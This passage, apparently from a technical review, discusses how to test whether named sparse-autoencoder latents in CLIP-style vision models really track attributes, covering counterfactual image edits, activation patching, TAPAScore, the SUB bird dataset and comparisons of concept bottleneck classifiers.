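An edit can match in size and still be unrealistic. Gu and colleagues found that the plain gradient direction made the decoded pictures collapse at relative strengths where their combined latents still worked. A realistic value for one latent can also be unrealistic in combination with the others, as when a tester gives "snow" its usual strength in a photograph of a tropical beach. Taking the value from a similar photograph reduces this problem.

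Testing a latent's name requires a comparison that could show the name is wrong. If a latent called "red" really responds to cardboard punnets, removing it may still lower the strawberry score, as the name predicts. Removing it for strawberries on a plate and for green apples in a punnet would distinguish the two explanations. The removal should affect only the strawberries if the latent responds to red, and only the apples if it responds to punnets.

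## Editing the image

Setting a latent to zero shows what the classifier does without it, but not which changes to a picture would normally lower it. To find that out, a tester has to edit the picture, for example by repainting a strawberry grey, and then measure the latent and the class score again.

### Three uses of an edited picture

A counterfactual image pair consists of an original photo x and an edited photo x′ that is meant to differ in only one attribute. Let a be the concept score or latent activation named after that attribute, and let s be the class score. One pair can support three claims.

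| Claim | Comparison |
|---|---|
| The score or latent responds to the attribute | a for x against a for x′ |
| The output responds to the attribute | s for x against s for x′ |
| The output responds through the latent | s for x′ against s for x′ with the latent held at its value for x |

Turning a strawberry grey in an image may lower a latent named "red" and change the class score, but the two changes together don't show whether that latent was among those that affected the score. The latent could have no effect on the model's output, while the colour reaches the score by another route. Similarly, turning up the heating raises the reading on a thermometer and softens butter, but the butter would soften even if someone held the thermometer's needle still.

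The edit also has to change the right part of the picture, which may not be where the latent is active. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) tested this on SAEs trained on CLIP ViT-L/14. Starting from a blank image, it inserted patches of the original photo and measured how quickly a latent's activation returned. Inserting the patches with the most estimated influence on the latent restored its activation much faster than inserting the patches where it was most active. So a latent that is active on a strawberry's leaves may be responding to the fruit below them.

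### Holding a latent at its old value

To test whether the output changes through latent k, a tester takes four steps:

1. Run the image encoder on the original photo and record the latent's value, z(k).
2. Run it on the edited photo up to the same layer, which gives a new activation v′ and a new value z′(k).
3. Put the old value back: v(held) = v′ + (z(k) − z′(k)) · d(k), where d(k) is the latent's direction.
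4. Run the remaining layers and compare the class score with the scores from the two ordinary runs.

Step 3 leaves the SAE's reconstruction error in place. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) changes latents in this way to alter the behaviour of models that choose actions.

In an invented example, grey paint lowers a photo's similarity to "strawberry" from 0.30 to 0.24, and the "red" latent falls from 0.50 to 0.10. With the latent held at 0.50, the grey photo scores 0.28. The share of the change that passed through the latent is

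(0.28 − 0.24) / (0.30 − 0.24) = 0.04 / 0.06 = 2/3

The remaining third reached the score by other routes. If the held score had stayed at 0.24, the latent would have been a bystander.

When the SAE is applied to the final image vector, the tester can again calculate the effect of the edit in advance, so the only unknown is how much the latent changed.

The test also works in reverse, by inserting the edited photo's value into the original run. This is activation patching, which *PatchLens* (2026) explains with two language model prompts. The model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If copying an activation from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run moves the answer towards "Paris", that activation carried information that distinguishes the two prompts. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) refers to the resulting change in the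 output by its standard name, the indirect effect.

Lowering a latent in the run on the red photo and raising it in the run on the grey photo can give different results. Suppose that two latents both respond to red and a later layer uses whichever is larger. Lowering one of them in the red run changes nothing, because the other is still high. Holding one high in the grey run restores the whole score. A tester who ran only the first test would wrongly conclude that the latent has no role, so it is worth running both.

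An experiment that holds many latents at their original values needs a control. If every latent were held, the activation would equal the original except for the SAE's error, and most of the change in the output would usually disappear, whatever the latents meant. The held group should therefore restore more of the original output than an equally large group of other latents whose activations changed by as much.

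The effect of an intervention also depends on the layer. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026) patched edited images in three generative vision-language models. Replacing the vectors for the edited region had a large effect in early layers and almost none in later ones. In still later layers, replacing the vector at the last position nearly reproduced the other image's verdict. If information moves similarly inside CLIP, holding a latent only on the strawberry's own patches could fail in a late layer because the colour has already reached the vector that becomes the output.

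### The closest tests on CLIP

No one seems to have published a complete edit-and-hold test of named SAE latents in a CLIP-style model. The closest work is on typographic attacks, in which the attacker edits the image by adding a word to it.

*Dyslexify* (2025) changed how much attention a group of heads in CLIP gave to the image patches while the model classified pictures with a misleading word written on them. Reducing this attention lowered the probability of the written word and raised that of the real object, which shows that much of the word's effect passes through those heads. But the experiment did not restore each head's value from the same photo without the word, so reducing attention may also have removed other things that the heads normally contribute.

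*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) gives two examples with ViT-B/16, a boar labelled "cauliflower" and a melon labelled "pot". Changing the attention of a set of heads corrected both classifications. One of these heads picked out "cauliflower" but missed "pot", while another covered all of "pot" but only part of "cauliflower". Changing a single head could therefore work on one image but fail on another, even if the heads together produce the effect.

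Joseph and colleagues came close to holding latents at their pre-attack values when they set 495 text-related latents to zero in attacked pictures. The two edits are the same if those latents were inactive before the attack. Because they zeroed all 495 together, the result supports a broad label such as "written text" but not the label of any single latent.

Other studies have patched activations without using named latents. *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2025) copied activations from clean runs into corrupted runs in several models, including some with CLIP's design. In the CLIP-style models, it traced failures to combine text and vision to the components that pool and project the final vectors. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied a vision transformer trained to count. Copying one object's middle-layer activation from a run on a picture of two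 objects into a run on a picture of one changed the model's answer from 1 to 2.

Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) worked in the opposite direction, from latent to picture, in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*. Their method, DiDAE, changes one latent in CLIP's image vector and uses a generative decoder to turn the result into a new picture. It counts the change only if the new picture flips the classifier's answer and the intended latent actually changed.

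They applied it to a classifier that tells freight cars from passenger cars, using a public SAE with 6,144 latents. The latent that dominated the pictures, "trains", doesn't help tell the two apart. A latent named "tracks" produced 40 verified flips. The picture pairs also showed that this name was too broad, because the latent responded to a view straight down a receding track and not to rails in general. Another latent, named "bin", changed the body of the car.

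This is good evidence that the classifier responds to the pictures the latents produce. However, the classifier was built on DINOv3, while the latents came from CLIP. Because the latents were not part of the classifier's computation, nobody could hold a latent at its old value inside the classifier.

### Birds with substituted attributes

Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025), in *SUB*, tested the concept scores themselves. Their dataset has 38,400 generated pictures of birds, each with one attribute unusual for its species, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. It covers 768 combinations of 33 species and 32 attributes, with 50 pictures per combination.

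Asking an image generator for a blue jay with a yellow crown often produces an ordinary blue jay. Bader and colleagues therefore generated two pictures at once from the same random noise, one of the blue jay and one of a bird on which the generator could easily draw a yellow crown. At each step, they averaged the generator's predictions for the two pictures where the predictions were similar and left them unchanged where they differed. They gradually loosened this link so that the pictures ended up separate, then discarded the picture of the second bird.

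Bader and colleagues made 500 pictures per combination and used a vision-language model to identify the attribute in each one. They kept the 50 correctly identified pictures with the highest model confidence, and dropped the combination if there were too few. People then checked 40 pictures per attribute, and the researchers removed any attribute that was correct in less than 90% of them. For the 17 attributes that SUB shares with the usual bird bottlenecks, people judged 98.9% of the labels correct.

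The table shows how often a model reported the new attribute and how often it still reported the old one. The bottlenecks answered yes or no for each attribute. The CLIP-style models chose the best match from a group, such as all the crown colours, so guessing would pick the new attribute 9.3% of the time.

| Model | New attribute reported | Replaced attribute still reported |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck, trained on species labels | 40.8% | 48.4% |
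| Bottleneck, trained on labels for each photo | 32.8% | 26.4% |
| Separate network for each concept | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Concept embedding model | 45.7% | 12.8% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 39.2% | 26.9% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 45.5% | 26.8% |
| SigLIP 400m | 45.7% | 18.3% |
| EVA-CLIP | 46.8% | 22.4% |

People found the new attribute more than 92% of the time and reported the old one about 3% of the time.

Bader and colleagues emphasise that every bottleneck detected the new attribute less often than a coin toss would. This comparison can mislead, because most attributes are absent from most birds. The separate networks almost always predicted that an attribute was absent, so they were always right about the replaced attribute but useless for detecting the new one.

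Comparing the two columns shows that the bottleneck trained on species labels predicted the removed attribute more often than the one present in the edited image, even though its concept accuracy on real photos for these attributes was 95.9%. It had mostly learned what each species usually looks like. When trained on labels for individual photos, the bottleneck predicted the present attribute more often, but only by about six points.

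CLIP and similar models chose the new attribute four or five times as often as chance, so they do respond to the edit, but they also chose the replaced attribute two to three times as often as chance. Bader and colleagues interpret the choice of the replaced attribute as the model inferring attributes from the species, which fits the concept hallucination that Kazmierczak and colleagues found for parts. Colour errors could have another cause. A blue jay with a yellow crown is still mostly blue, so CLIP may detect real blue in the picture and assign it to the crown, as it assigned an aubergine's purple to a lemon. The table can't distinguish the two explanations, but results for shapes and patterns alone might.

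### Making true pairs

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) point out that SUB doesn't contain pictures of the same bird before and after a change. A generated blue jay with a yellow crown can only be compared with other blue jays, which differ in pose, background and light. If a latent is more active on one picture than another, any of these differences could be the reason.

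Klotz and colleagues made two sets of true pairs with the image-editing model Flux2. For synCUB, Flux2 received a photo of a bird, a second photo showing the desired attribute, and instructions to change only that attribute and preserve the bird's identity, pose and background. Of 3,063 pairs, 2,933 remained after checking, covering 43 attributes. For synCOCO, Flux2 removed one kind of object, such as an umbrella or a car, from an everyday scene. They didn't add objects, because putting a car where a table had been would make the scene implausible. They kept 2,534 of 9,000 pairs.

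An image classifier checked whether the edited attribute had changed as intended and flagged doubtful pairs for the researchers to inspect. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, was low, averaging 0.42 across attributes on the original bird photos and 0.28 on the edited ones.

When the researchers inspected the synCOCO pairs that the classifier had passed, they rejected 36.1%, mostly because part of the object was still visible. They inspected every pair in the final synCOCO but only the flagged pairs in synCUB. In a later blind check, they rejected 10.7% of a sample of unflagged synCUB pairs, so roughly one in ten unflagged pairs probably contains a bad edit. They also rejected 20.7% of a sample of flagged pairs, whereas the original inspection had removed only about 8% of them, which suggests that even careful inspectors don't always agree on whether an edit changed just one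 thing.

### Matching latents to attributes

Before editing can test a latent, someone has to decide which attribute the latent stands for. Klotz and colleagues do this with the original photos and their human labels. They treat a latent as on if its activation is above zero and off otherwise, then compare its pattern across the photos with the labels for an attribute:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of photos with the latent on that have the attribute. R is the share of photos with the attribute in which the latent is on. F1 is 1 if the latent is on in exactly the photos that have the attribute.

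An SAE may divide one attribute among several latents. Suppose four photos show a striped belly, and one latent is on for two of them and another for the other two. Each latent alone has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so its F1 is 0.67, but together they match the labels perfectly. The method of Klotz and colleagues therefore picks the best latent, sets aside the photos it accounts for, and looks for another latent to cover the rest. It stops after three latents or when the match no longer improves. The group counts as on if any of its latents is on.

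This bases latents' names on photographs and human labels, which is a firmer basis than the nearest word in a dictionary, but it is still a correlation. Klotz and colleagues show a latent matched to "sports ball" for which the most strongly activating pictures were all of tennis, including one with no visible ball.

### TAPAScore

The Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score, or TAPAScore, measures whether the matched latents follow the edit. For each pair, let g be 1 if the attribute's group of latents is on and 0 if it is off. The change is

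δ = g(edited image) − g(original image)

so it is 1 if the group switches on, −1 if it switches off and 0 if it stays as it was. Averaging δ over all pairs gives Δ(add) for the attributes that the edits added and Δ(rem) for those they removed. Then

TAPAScore = Δ(add) − Δ(rem)

Take ten edits that change a solid breast to a spotted one. The "spotted" latents switch on in six pairs and off in one, a net 5 of 10, so Δ(add) = 0.5. The "solid" latents switch off in four pairs and on in one, a net 3 of 10, so Δ(rem) = −0.3. The score is

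0.5 − (−0.3) = 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8

Perfect latents would score 2. For synCOCO, where edits only remove objects, Klotz and colleagues set Δ(add) to zero and the maximum is 1.

The score depends only on whether a latent is on or off, so a latent that falls from 0.9 to 0.1 counts as unchanged. Klotz and colleagues chose this to avoid rewarding latents that represent different concepts at different activation strengths. However, the score also misses gradual responses, which may matter to the rest of the model.

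A latent can also pass with a name that is too narrow. The latents matched to "orange upperparts" were strongly active on birds with orange underparts. Painting a bird's back orange would switch them on and raise the score, but so might painting its belly. Testing the full name would also require painting only the belly orange and checking that the latents stay off.

### Results for trained and untrained SAEs

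Klotz and colleagues computed several popular measures for trained SAEs, an SAE with random weights, and random activations. TAPAScore dropped to nearly zero in both random conditions, on birds and everyday scenes. The match with human labels also dropped clearly.

By contrast, the monosemanticity score, which measures how similar a latent's most activating images are to one another, barely changed. FMS, which uses a predictor trained to link latents with attributes, separated trained from random SAEs on everyday scenes but not on birds. A measure of how well the SAE preserves the arrangement of images in the original space was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained one, so it is not a reliable way to judge SAEs on its own.

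Klotz and colleagues next varied the dictionary size from 128 to 4,096 latents. For TopK SAEs, a common type that keeps a fixed number of latents active, the match with the bird labels improved up to 2,048 latents, even after subtracting the match of an untrained SAE of the same size. But TAPAScore peaked at a small size and then fell sharply. On everyday scenes, three of the four types of SAE responded worse to edits at the largest sizes, while their match with the labels held steady or improved. The fourth type, Matryoshka, which learns nested dictionaries, kept improving up to 2,048 latents.

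Across all the bird SAEs, a better match with the labels correlated with a better response to edits. On everyday scenes, this correlation was close to zero or negative, depending on how the latents were matched. A good match on existing photographs therefore can't replace testing with edited images.

Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate dictionary sizes, but this advice may not apply to larger SAEs such as those of Joseph and colleagues, which have 49,152 latents. The bird dataset has fewer than 12,000 photos, and for two SAE types the reconstruction error on unseen birds rose as the dictionary grew. Klotz and colleagues suggest that these SAEs were overfitting, and a large dictionary trained on far more images might not have that problem. The decline was also milder for most SAEs trained on DINOv2.

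TAPAScore tests only whether latents respond to an attribute. It involves no class score and no text prompt, so a latent could score perfectly without affecting how CLIP labels the bird.

### Gradual edits

Penzel and Denzler (2025), in *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, test the output instead, and they edit the picture in many small steps. An image editor follows an instruction such as "darken the fur" with increasing strength, and the model classifies the picture at each step. The score is the average size of the change in the output:

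property gradient = (1 / n) · Σ |dF/dx|, summed over the n steps

F is the model's output and x is the strength of the attribute. A value of 0.01 means that the output changes by an average of one percentage point per step.

Editing an image in many small steps can reveal effects that a comparison of only two images would not show. Penzel and Denzler describe a young person whose hair turns from brown to grey to white. An age classifier might predict "old" for grey hair and "young" again for white hair, which could be bleached for fashion. If the output for "old" goes from 0.2 to 0.6 and back to 0.2, comparing the first and last images shows no effect.

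A permutation test checks for noise by shuffling the order of the outputs 10,000 times and comparing the original order's score with the shuffled scores. Neighbouring outputs have similar values when a response is smooth, and shuffling makes neighbours less similar. A significant result therefore mainly shows that the response was orderly, and the response can still be tiny.

The validation used three classifiers that tell cats from dogs. One had learned from ordinary photos, one from dark cats and light dogs, and one from light cats and dark dogs. Darkening the fur in a photo of a dog flipped the answers of both biased classifiers but not of the ordinary one. The property gradients were 0.0109 and 0.0110 for the biased classifiers and 0.0099 for the ordinary one, a much smaller difference than the flips suggest. The gradients for the background were all statistically significant, but none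 exceeded 0.0006. Interpreting the score therefore also requires the curve of outputs and the flips.

Penzel and Denzler tested CLIP ViT-B/32 by rotating real objects instead of using an image editor. They photographed three toys (an elephant, a giraffe and a stegosaurus) as each turned on a turntable, then compared the photos with ten text descriptions. The similarity to the correct animal was highest when the toy stood sideways and lowest when it faced toward or away from the camera. Near those low points, the similarity to the wrong animals was highest. The pattern was much the same for all ten descriptions.

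Real photographs of the same toy elephant turned to different angles show that orientation affects CLIP's output. They don't show which feature of the picture is responsible, since turning the elephant also changes its outline and hides parts of its body. One could test a latent named "side view" by holding it at the value it has when the toy is sideways while the toy turns.

### Fruit in unusual colours

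Gare and colleagues tested the effect of colour on CLIP without making pairs of images. They started with a public dataset of 37 kinds of fruit and vegetables, where CLIP RN50 classified 81.02% of the test photos correctly. They then combined the 37 names with nine colours, searched the web for phrases such as "purple lemon" and removed irrelevant results. CLIP's accuracy on these new images fell to 51.25%.

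The fall of 30 points mixes the effect of colour with the effect of unusual pictures, although Gare and colleagues attribute all of it to colour. When CLIP takes a yellow aubergine for a lemon, colour seems to be the reason, but the two sets contain different pictures, so colour isn't the only difference between them. A search for "purple lemon" finds drawings and digitally altered photos as well as rare varieties, and CLIP might misclassify some of these in any colour.

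The new set may allow a better comparison. Gare and colleagues used all 333 combinations of nine colours and 37 names, so some phrases must describe ordinary fruit, such as a green apple. Comparing usual with unusual colours within this set would keep the source of the pictures the same. Counting how often the wrong answer was a fruit of the colour shown would also help.

Attribute prompts chosen from images raised accuracy on both sets, to 85.63% and 55.09%. Accuracy still fell 30.5 points from the first set to the second, compared with 29.8 for plain CLIP, so the attributes improved accuracy but didn't make the classifier less sensitive to the change between sets.

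### When an edit changes too much

The main objection to tests with generated pictures is that the generator may change more than the tester asked for. It was trained on photographs in which certain attributes occur together, so a request to give a bird a yellow crown may also change its beak. *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (2024) includes examples of failed edits from the generator it used to make its image pairs. Penzel and Denzler also show failures and accept that a generator trained on ordinary photographs can't in general reveal what a real intervention would look like. Their own editor was at least trained on examples of edits.

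If an edit fails and leaves the breast solid instead of spotted, good latents will rightly stay off, which lowers their TAPAScore and makes the test too strict. An edit that makes extra changes can raise the score of a bad latent, for example if it adds a forest background along with the spotted breast and the latent responds to forests.

Klotz and colleagues checked for unintended changes using the latents matched to attributes that the edit should have left alone. On average, 12% of these attributes switched on or off in synCOCO and 21% in synCUB. They call this drift low and conclude that it can't explain the high TAPAScores. Random drift in both directions would cancel out in the average, but 21% is a lot for an edit meant to change only one thing. Some of the drift may come from the way latents are matched, since "yellow head" and "yellow throat" can share a latent for yellow, and some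 from the edits themselves.

Comparisons between SAEs are more reliable than the scores themselves, because every SAE is tested on the same pairs. A flawed edit could still favour one SAE over another, but it is unlikely to explain why trained SAEs respond and untrained ones don't.

Human inspection catches obvious faults but not small changes in texture that affect only the model. Two further controls would help with those. One is to run the photo through the editor with an instruction to change nothing, which measures the effect of the editor itself. The other is to make an irrelevant change of similar size, such as recolouring the plate under the strawberry.

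Some edits, such as the turntable, don't use a generator. Penzel and Denzler also pasted coloured patches into photos of skin cancer, because the patches often appear in photos of harmless moles. A classifier trained on such photos changed its answer from cancer to harmless, and the tester knew exactly which pixels had changed. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) flipped photos horizontally to test answers about left and right, and kept only pairs that the model answered correctly both times. Flipping adds no artefacts from a generator, but it works for very few attributes and can't change a strawberry's colour, for example.

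The edit-and-hold test also partly protects against edits that change more than colour. Suppose grey paint also makes the strawberry look like plastic. Holding the "red" latent restores only the part of the score that was lost through that latent, so the loss due to the plastic look remains if the latent responds only to colour. If the latent also responds to plastic, the test will overstate the role of colour, and the tester needs another pair of images in which the strawberry is changed to look like plastic but stays red.

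## Tests applied to both external attributes and internal features

Most tests of CLIP-style models use either externally generated attributes or internally derived features. These tests also differ in their encoders and measures, so comparing their results can't show which kind describes the model better. A few studies apply the same test to both kinds.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A fair comparison of external attributes and internal features changes only the source of the concepts. Both must use the same encoder, because a larger version of CLIP is more accurate whatever the concepts are. They must also use the same number of concepts, because a longer list passes more of the image vector to the classifier head. The heads must have the same form and be trained on the same images. Menon and Vondrick's descriptor classifier has no trained weights, so it will usually be less accurate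 than a bottleneck trained on labelled images, even if its attributes are better.

Names can also bias the result. GPT-3's phrases serve as their own names, while an SAE latent is often named with the nearest word in a dictionary. If people find the phrases clearer, the reason may only be that the latents have worse names. To control for this, a tester could hide the original phrases, collect the pictures that score highest along each direction, and have the same language model name both the phrases and the latents from those pictures.

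Neither the external attributes nor the internal features should have been trained to do well on the measure being tested. The test also needs an equally long list of random directions or random words. If these do as well as the attributes and features, the test can't distinguish a meaningful concept from a meaningless one. None of the studies below meets all these conditions.

### Interpretable latents and steerable latents

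Kulkarni and colleagues trained an SAE with 65,536 latents on a late layer of CLIP's ViT-L/14 image encoder and gave each latent two scores. Their interpretability score is the strength of the match that CLIP-Dissect finds when it labels a latent. If q(j) lists the activations of latent j on a set of pictures, and P(k) lists CLIP's similarity between each picture and concept k, the score is

interpretability(j) = max over k of match(P(k), q(j))

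A high score means that the latent is active on the same pictures that CLIP's text encoder matches to the concept, but those pictures may not show the concept. For example, CLIP often matches "tail" to photos of animals whose tails are out of view, and a latent that is active on the same photos would score well.

The steerability score uses LLaVA, a model that passes activations from CLIP's image encoder to a language model. Kulkarni and colleagues gave LLaVA a plain white picture and asked, "What is shown in this image? Use exactly one word!" They set one latent to 50 on every patch, decoded the result and compared LLaVA's answer with the latent's label:

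steerability(j) = cosine similarity between the sentence vectors of the answer and the label

One version of the test keeps the other latents at their values for the white picture, and another sets them to zero. When the others were set to zero, a latent labelled "bathroom" made LLaVA answer "bathroom", while one labelled "chocolate syrup" made it answer "cookie". The steerability score of Joseph and colleagues does not depend on a latent's label, but this test gives a lower score to a latent that steers strongly towards a word other than its label.

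The table shows the share of latents above and below the average on each score. The labels came from Broden, a list of 1,197 visual concepts.

| | Low steerability | High steerability |
|---|---|---|
| Low interpretability | 36.3% | 25.0% |
| High interpretability | 19.9% | 18.8% |

Interpretability and steerability are almost unrelated. If they were independent, 17.0% of the latents would be high on both, which is close to the 18.8% observed. Among the interpretable latents, 49% were steerable, compared with 41% of the others. A latent that matches a word well is therefore only slightly more likely to push LLaVA towards that word.

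The shares depend on the threshold. Kulkarni and colleagues also measured the model's own neurons in that layer, which had an average steerability of 0.173, compared with 0.232 for the latents. With 0.173 as the threshold, 29.1% of the latents were high on both interpretability and steerability. About 75% of the interpretable latents and 71% of the others were steerable, so the link between the two scores was still weak.

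They describe the latents that scored low on both interpretability and steerability as largely inactive. However, another of their measurements suggests that these latents are important for reconstruction. Setting one of them to zero increased the SAE's reconstruction error by an average of 0.000016, about 11 times as much as for latents that were interpretable but not steerable. An explanation that lists only interpretable latents may therefore omit much of what the SAE preserves.

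### Concepts the SAE lacks

Kulkarni and colleagues also checked how many concepts from several word lists CLIP-Dissect could find among the 65,536 latents.

| Word list | Concepts in the list | Found in the SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Broden | 1,197 | 96.3% |
| ImageNet concepts from VLG-CBM | 4,729 | 72.8% |
| ImageNet concepts from DECIDER | 7,827 | 55.3% |
| Common English words, short list | 3,000 | 61.9% |
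| Common English words, long list | 20,000 | 28.0% |

The SAE learned from ImageNet images but missed 27% and 45% of the concepts in the two ImageNet lists. More than a quarter of the external attributes that a language model wrote for VLG-CBM had no latent of their own.

CLIP may still have those concepts. CLIP-Dissect gives each latent only its best label, so "crimson" would count as missing if "scarlet" always matched slightly better. The SAE might also represent a concept with several latents. But CLIP-Dissect always returns a label, so a concept could also count as found because of a weak match.

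### Replacing the weakest latents

Kulkarni and colleagues built a hybrid called CB-SAE. They added each latent's two scores and kept only the 30,000 latents with the highest totals. They then trained about 2,200 new units for concepts from the VLG-CBM list that the remaining latents did not cover.

Training had three aims. First, the new units had to restore the reconstruction quality lost by deleting latents. Second, their activations had to follow a smaller CLIP model's scores for the chosen phrases. Third, the concept encoder had to produce those same concept scores when given the reconstructed activation, which was meant to make the units better at steering.

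The table shows average scores for the version used with LLaVA. The original latents have lower averages here than with Broden, probably because the labels came from a different list.

| Units | Interpretability | Steerability, other units at zero | Steerability, other units at white-picture values |
|---|---|---|---|
| All original latents | 0.154 | 0.198 | 0.203 |
| Deleted latents | 0.084 | 0.144 | 0.162 |
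| Latents kept | 0.238 | 0.263 | 0.252 |
| New units | 0.323 | 0.231 | 0.219 |
| Kept latents and new units together | 0.244 | 0.261 | 0.250 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from deleting low-scoring units, which would raise almost any average. Deletion raised average interpretability from 0.154 to 0.238, and the new units raised it only to 0.244. The new units slightly lowered average steerability. Kulkarni and colleagues report overall gains of 32.1% in interpretability and 14.5% in steerability across models and measures, but those figures compare the whole hybrid with the whole original SAE, so they include the effect of deletion.

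A more useful comparison is between the new units, whose names were chosen externally, and the latents, which were named after training. Both work on the same layer of the same encoder. The new units were more interpretable than even the latents that remained after deletion. This is hardly surprising, since the new units were trained to copy CLIP's scores for phrases, and CLIP-Dissect rates units higher when they agree with such scores. Kulkarni and colleagues evaluated the units with a larger CLIP model than they had used for training, but the two models could share many mistakes.

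Steerability is a better test because the units were not trained on LLaVA's answers. The new units scored higher than the average original latent but lower than the latents that were kept. The comparison is also uneven, with about 2,200 new units against 30,000 latents. Kulkarni and colleagues found that keeping fewer latents raised both average scores, so the best 2,200 latents would probably have had an even larger lead in steering. The new units were also at a disadvantage, because the concepts missing from the SAE may be harder to represent.

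They also trained a version with no SAE latents, in which every unit had a user-chosen concept. It scored 0.308 for interpretability and 0.238 and 0.232 on the two steerability measures. All three scores beat the original SAE's, but the hybrid still steered better. This suggests that training on words produces more useful units on average than unsupervised training, but that selection can find SAE latents that steer better than the average unit from either method.

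The scores measure only how a unit affects one particular downstream model. Kulkarni and colleagues built another CB-SAE for UnCLIP, an image generator that starts from a CLIP image vector. Among 1,329 concepts that the new units had in common, the correlation between steerability in LLaVA and in UnCLIP was only 0.06. The two systems use different CLIP models and layers, so the generator may not be the only cause of the low correlation. But the result suggests that a unit that makes LLaVA output "bread" may not have the same effect on another system. None of these tests measured CLIP's class scores.

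### SAE latents and language-model phrases in classifiers

Rao and colleagues compared external attributes and internal features by accuracy. Their bottleneck uses all the SAE's latents as concepts and trains a linear head on labelled images. The alternatives included LaBo, the label-free bottleneck, and CDM, a sparse bottleneck that also starts from a text list. Within each comparison, all the methods used the same version of CLIP, but each kept its own concept list and type of head.

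| Classifier | ImageNet, RN50 | CIFAR-100, RN50 | ImageNet, ViT-L/14 | CIFAR-100, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free bottleneck | 67.5% | 65.1% | not tested | not tested |
| LaBo | 68.9% | 69.1% | 84.0% | 86.0% |
| CDM | 72.2% | 67.6% | 83.4% | 86.4% |
| SAE latents | 72.9% | 67.5% | 83.6% | 86.0% |
| Linear classifier without a bottleneck | 73.3% | 70.3% | 83.9% | 87.5% |

The SAE latents outperformed the other bottlenecks on ImageNet with RN50, but LaBo beat them with ViT-L/14. On CIFAR-100, they beat both LaBo and CDM only with a third version of CLIP, ViT-B/16, scoring 82.1% against 81.2% for LaBo and 80.5% for CDM. Their largest lead was on Places365, a collection of scene photographs, where they scored 55.1% with ViT-B/16 against 52.6% for CDM. Rao and colleagues suggest that the web pictures used to train their SAE cover the objects in such scenes well.

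They also include Menon and Vondrick's descriptors, which scored 59.6% on ImageNet with RN50. We can infer little about the attributes from this 13-point gap, because the descriptor classifier was not trained on labelled ImageNet images.

The small differences between the trained bottlenecks are also hard to interpret. For RN50, the SAE has 8,192 latents, eight times the number of entries in the image vector. A long enough list of concept scores can preserve the image vector even when the directions are random, so high accuracy doesn't show that the latents' names are right. Rao and colleagues add a penalty that favours few nonzero weights, but they chose its strength by accuracy on held-out images, and zero was one of the options.

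*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* limits this problem by matching bottlenecks on the number of concepts that contribute to a decision, so none can gain accuracy just by spreading information over more scores. In this comparison, M-CBM, which finds its concepts through an SAE, was consistently more accurate than the earlier bottlenecks. It also predicted its concepts more accurately.

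M-CBM trains a new layer as its bottleneck instead of using the SAE latents themselves, because a latent's name is only a guess about what the latent responds to. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that accepts pictures, names each latent from ten pictures that activate it and ten that do not. GPT-4.1 then labels up to about 1,000 pictures for each concept according to whether they show the concept, and the new layer learns from those labels.

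The labelling avoids one flaw of VLG-CBM, whose object detector looked only for phrases listed for the picture's true class. M-CBM draws its pictures evenly across the classes. However, GPT-4.1 also receives the 25 pictures that activate the latent most strongly. If the name is "red" but all 25 pictures show cardboard punnets, GPT-4.1 might label pictures by whether they contain a punnet. The misleading name would then carry over to the new layer.

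The accuracy result therefore supports using an SAE to find concepts for a classifier, but it does not show that the original latents explain the encoder better than phrases from GPT-3 do.

### Discovered concepts filtered by a language model

Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, also start with an SAE, but their final concepts are phrases with directions from CLIP's text encoder. Their method has five steps:

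1. Train an SAE on CLIP's vectors for the training pictures.
2. Have a vision-language model describe the 20 pictures that activate each latent most strongly.
3. Have a language model turn these descriptions into ten possible concepts, score each from 1 to 10, and drop those that score 6 or less.
4. Select phrases whose text vectors together reproduce the image vectors as closely as possible.
5. Write each image vector as a weighted sum of the selected text vectors, discard the remainder, and train a linear head on the result.

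As in SpLiCE, the concept scores are the weights of the text vectors. The latent's direction from the first step determined which pictures the language models described, but the classifier does not use it to compute the scores. The concepts are therefore internally derived only in the sense that the search for them began with a latent.

On ViT-L/14, the method averaged 86.97% over 11 datasets, compared with 85.72% for LaBo and 87.38% for a linear classifier without a bottleneck. The decomposition makes a small gap to the plain classifier likely whatever the phrases mean, though Gong and colleagues interpret the gap as a success. The final image vector has 768 numbers, so 768 phrases with linearly independent text vectors could reproduce it exactly. Their search for the number of nonzero weights per image started at 650. Without training on labelled images, their classifier averaged 69.73%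 and plain CLIP 69.69%, as one would expect if the weighted sum nearly equals the image vector.

Their lead over LaBo was larger when few labelled pictures were available, averaging 5.01 points. But they used all the training pictures, without labels, to find and select the concepts, which may explain part of the advantage.

A more controlled experiment compared three sources of concepts using the same selection and scoring steps, encoder, head and bottleneck size. The discovered concepts gave higher average accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and birds than either GPT-3's phrases or a list from WordNet. The experiment included small bottlenecks, starting at 50 concepts, that can't reproduce the whole image vector. It is the best evidence from these accuracy tests that starting from the model can lead to more useful concepts.

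Even so, the discovered phrases came from descriptions of the dataset's own pictures, while GPT-3 wrote its phrases without seeing any. A control could give the describing model random groups of training pictures instead of the groups chosen by SAE latents. If the resulting phrases worked just as well, access to the pictures would explain the gain.

Gong and colleagues took concepts from one image encoder and used them with another. Accuracy fell when the encoders did not match. This suggests that the groups of pictures reflect something about the particular encoder, but it doesn't show whether CLIP uses the named attributes.

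### Ratings and human labels

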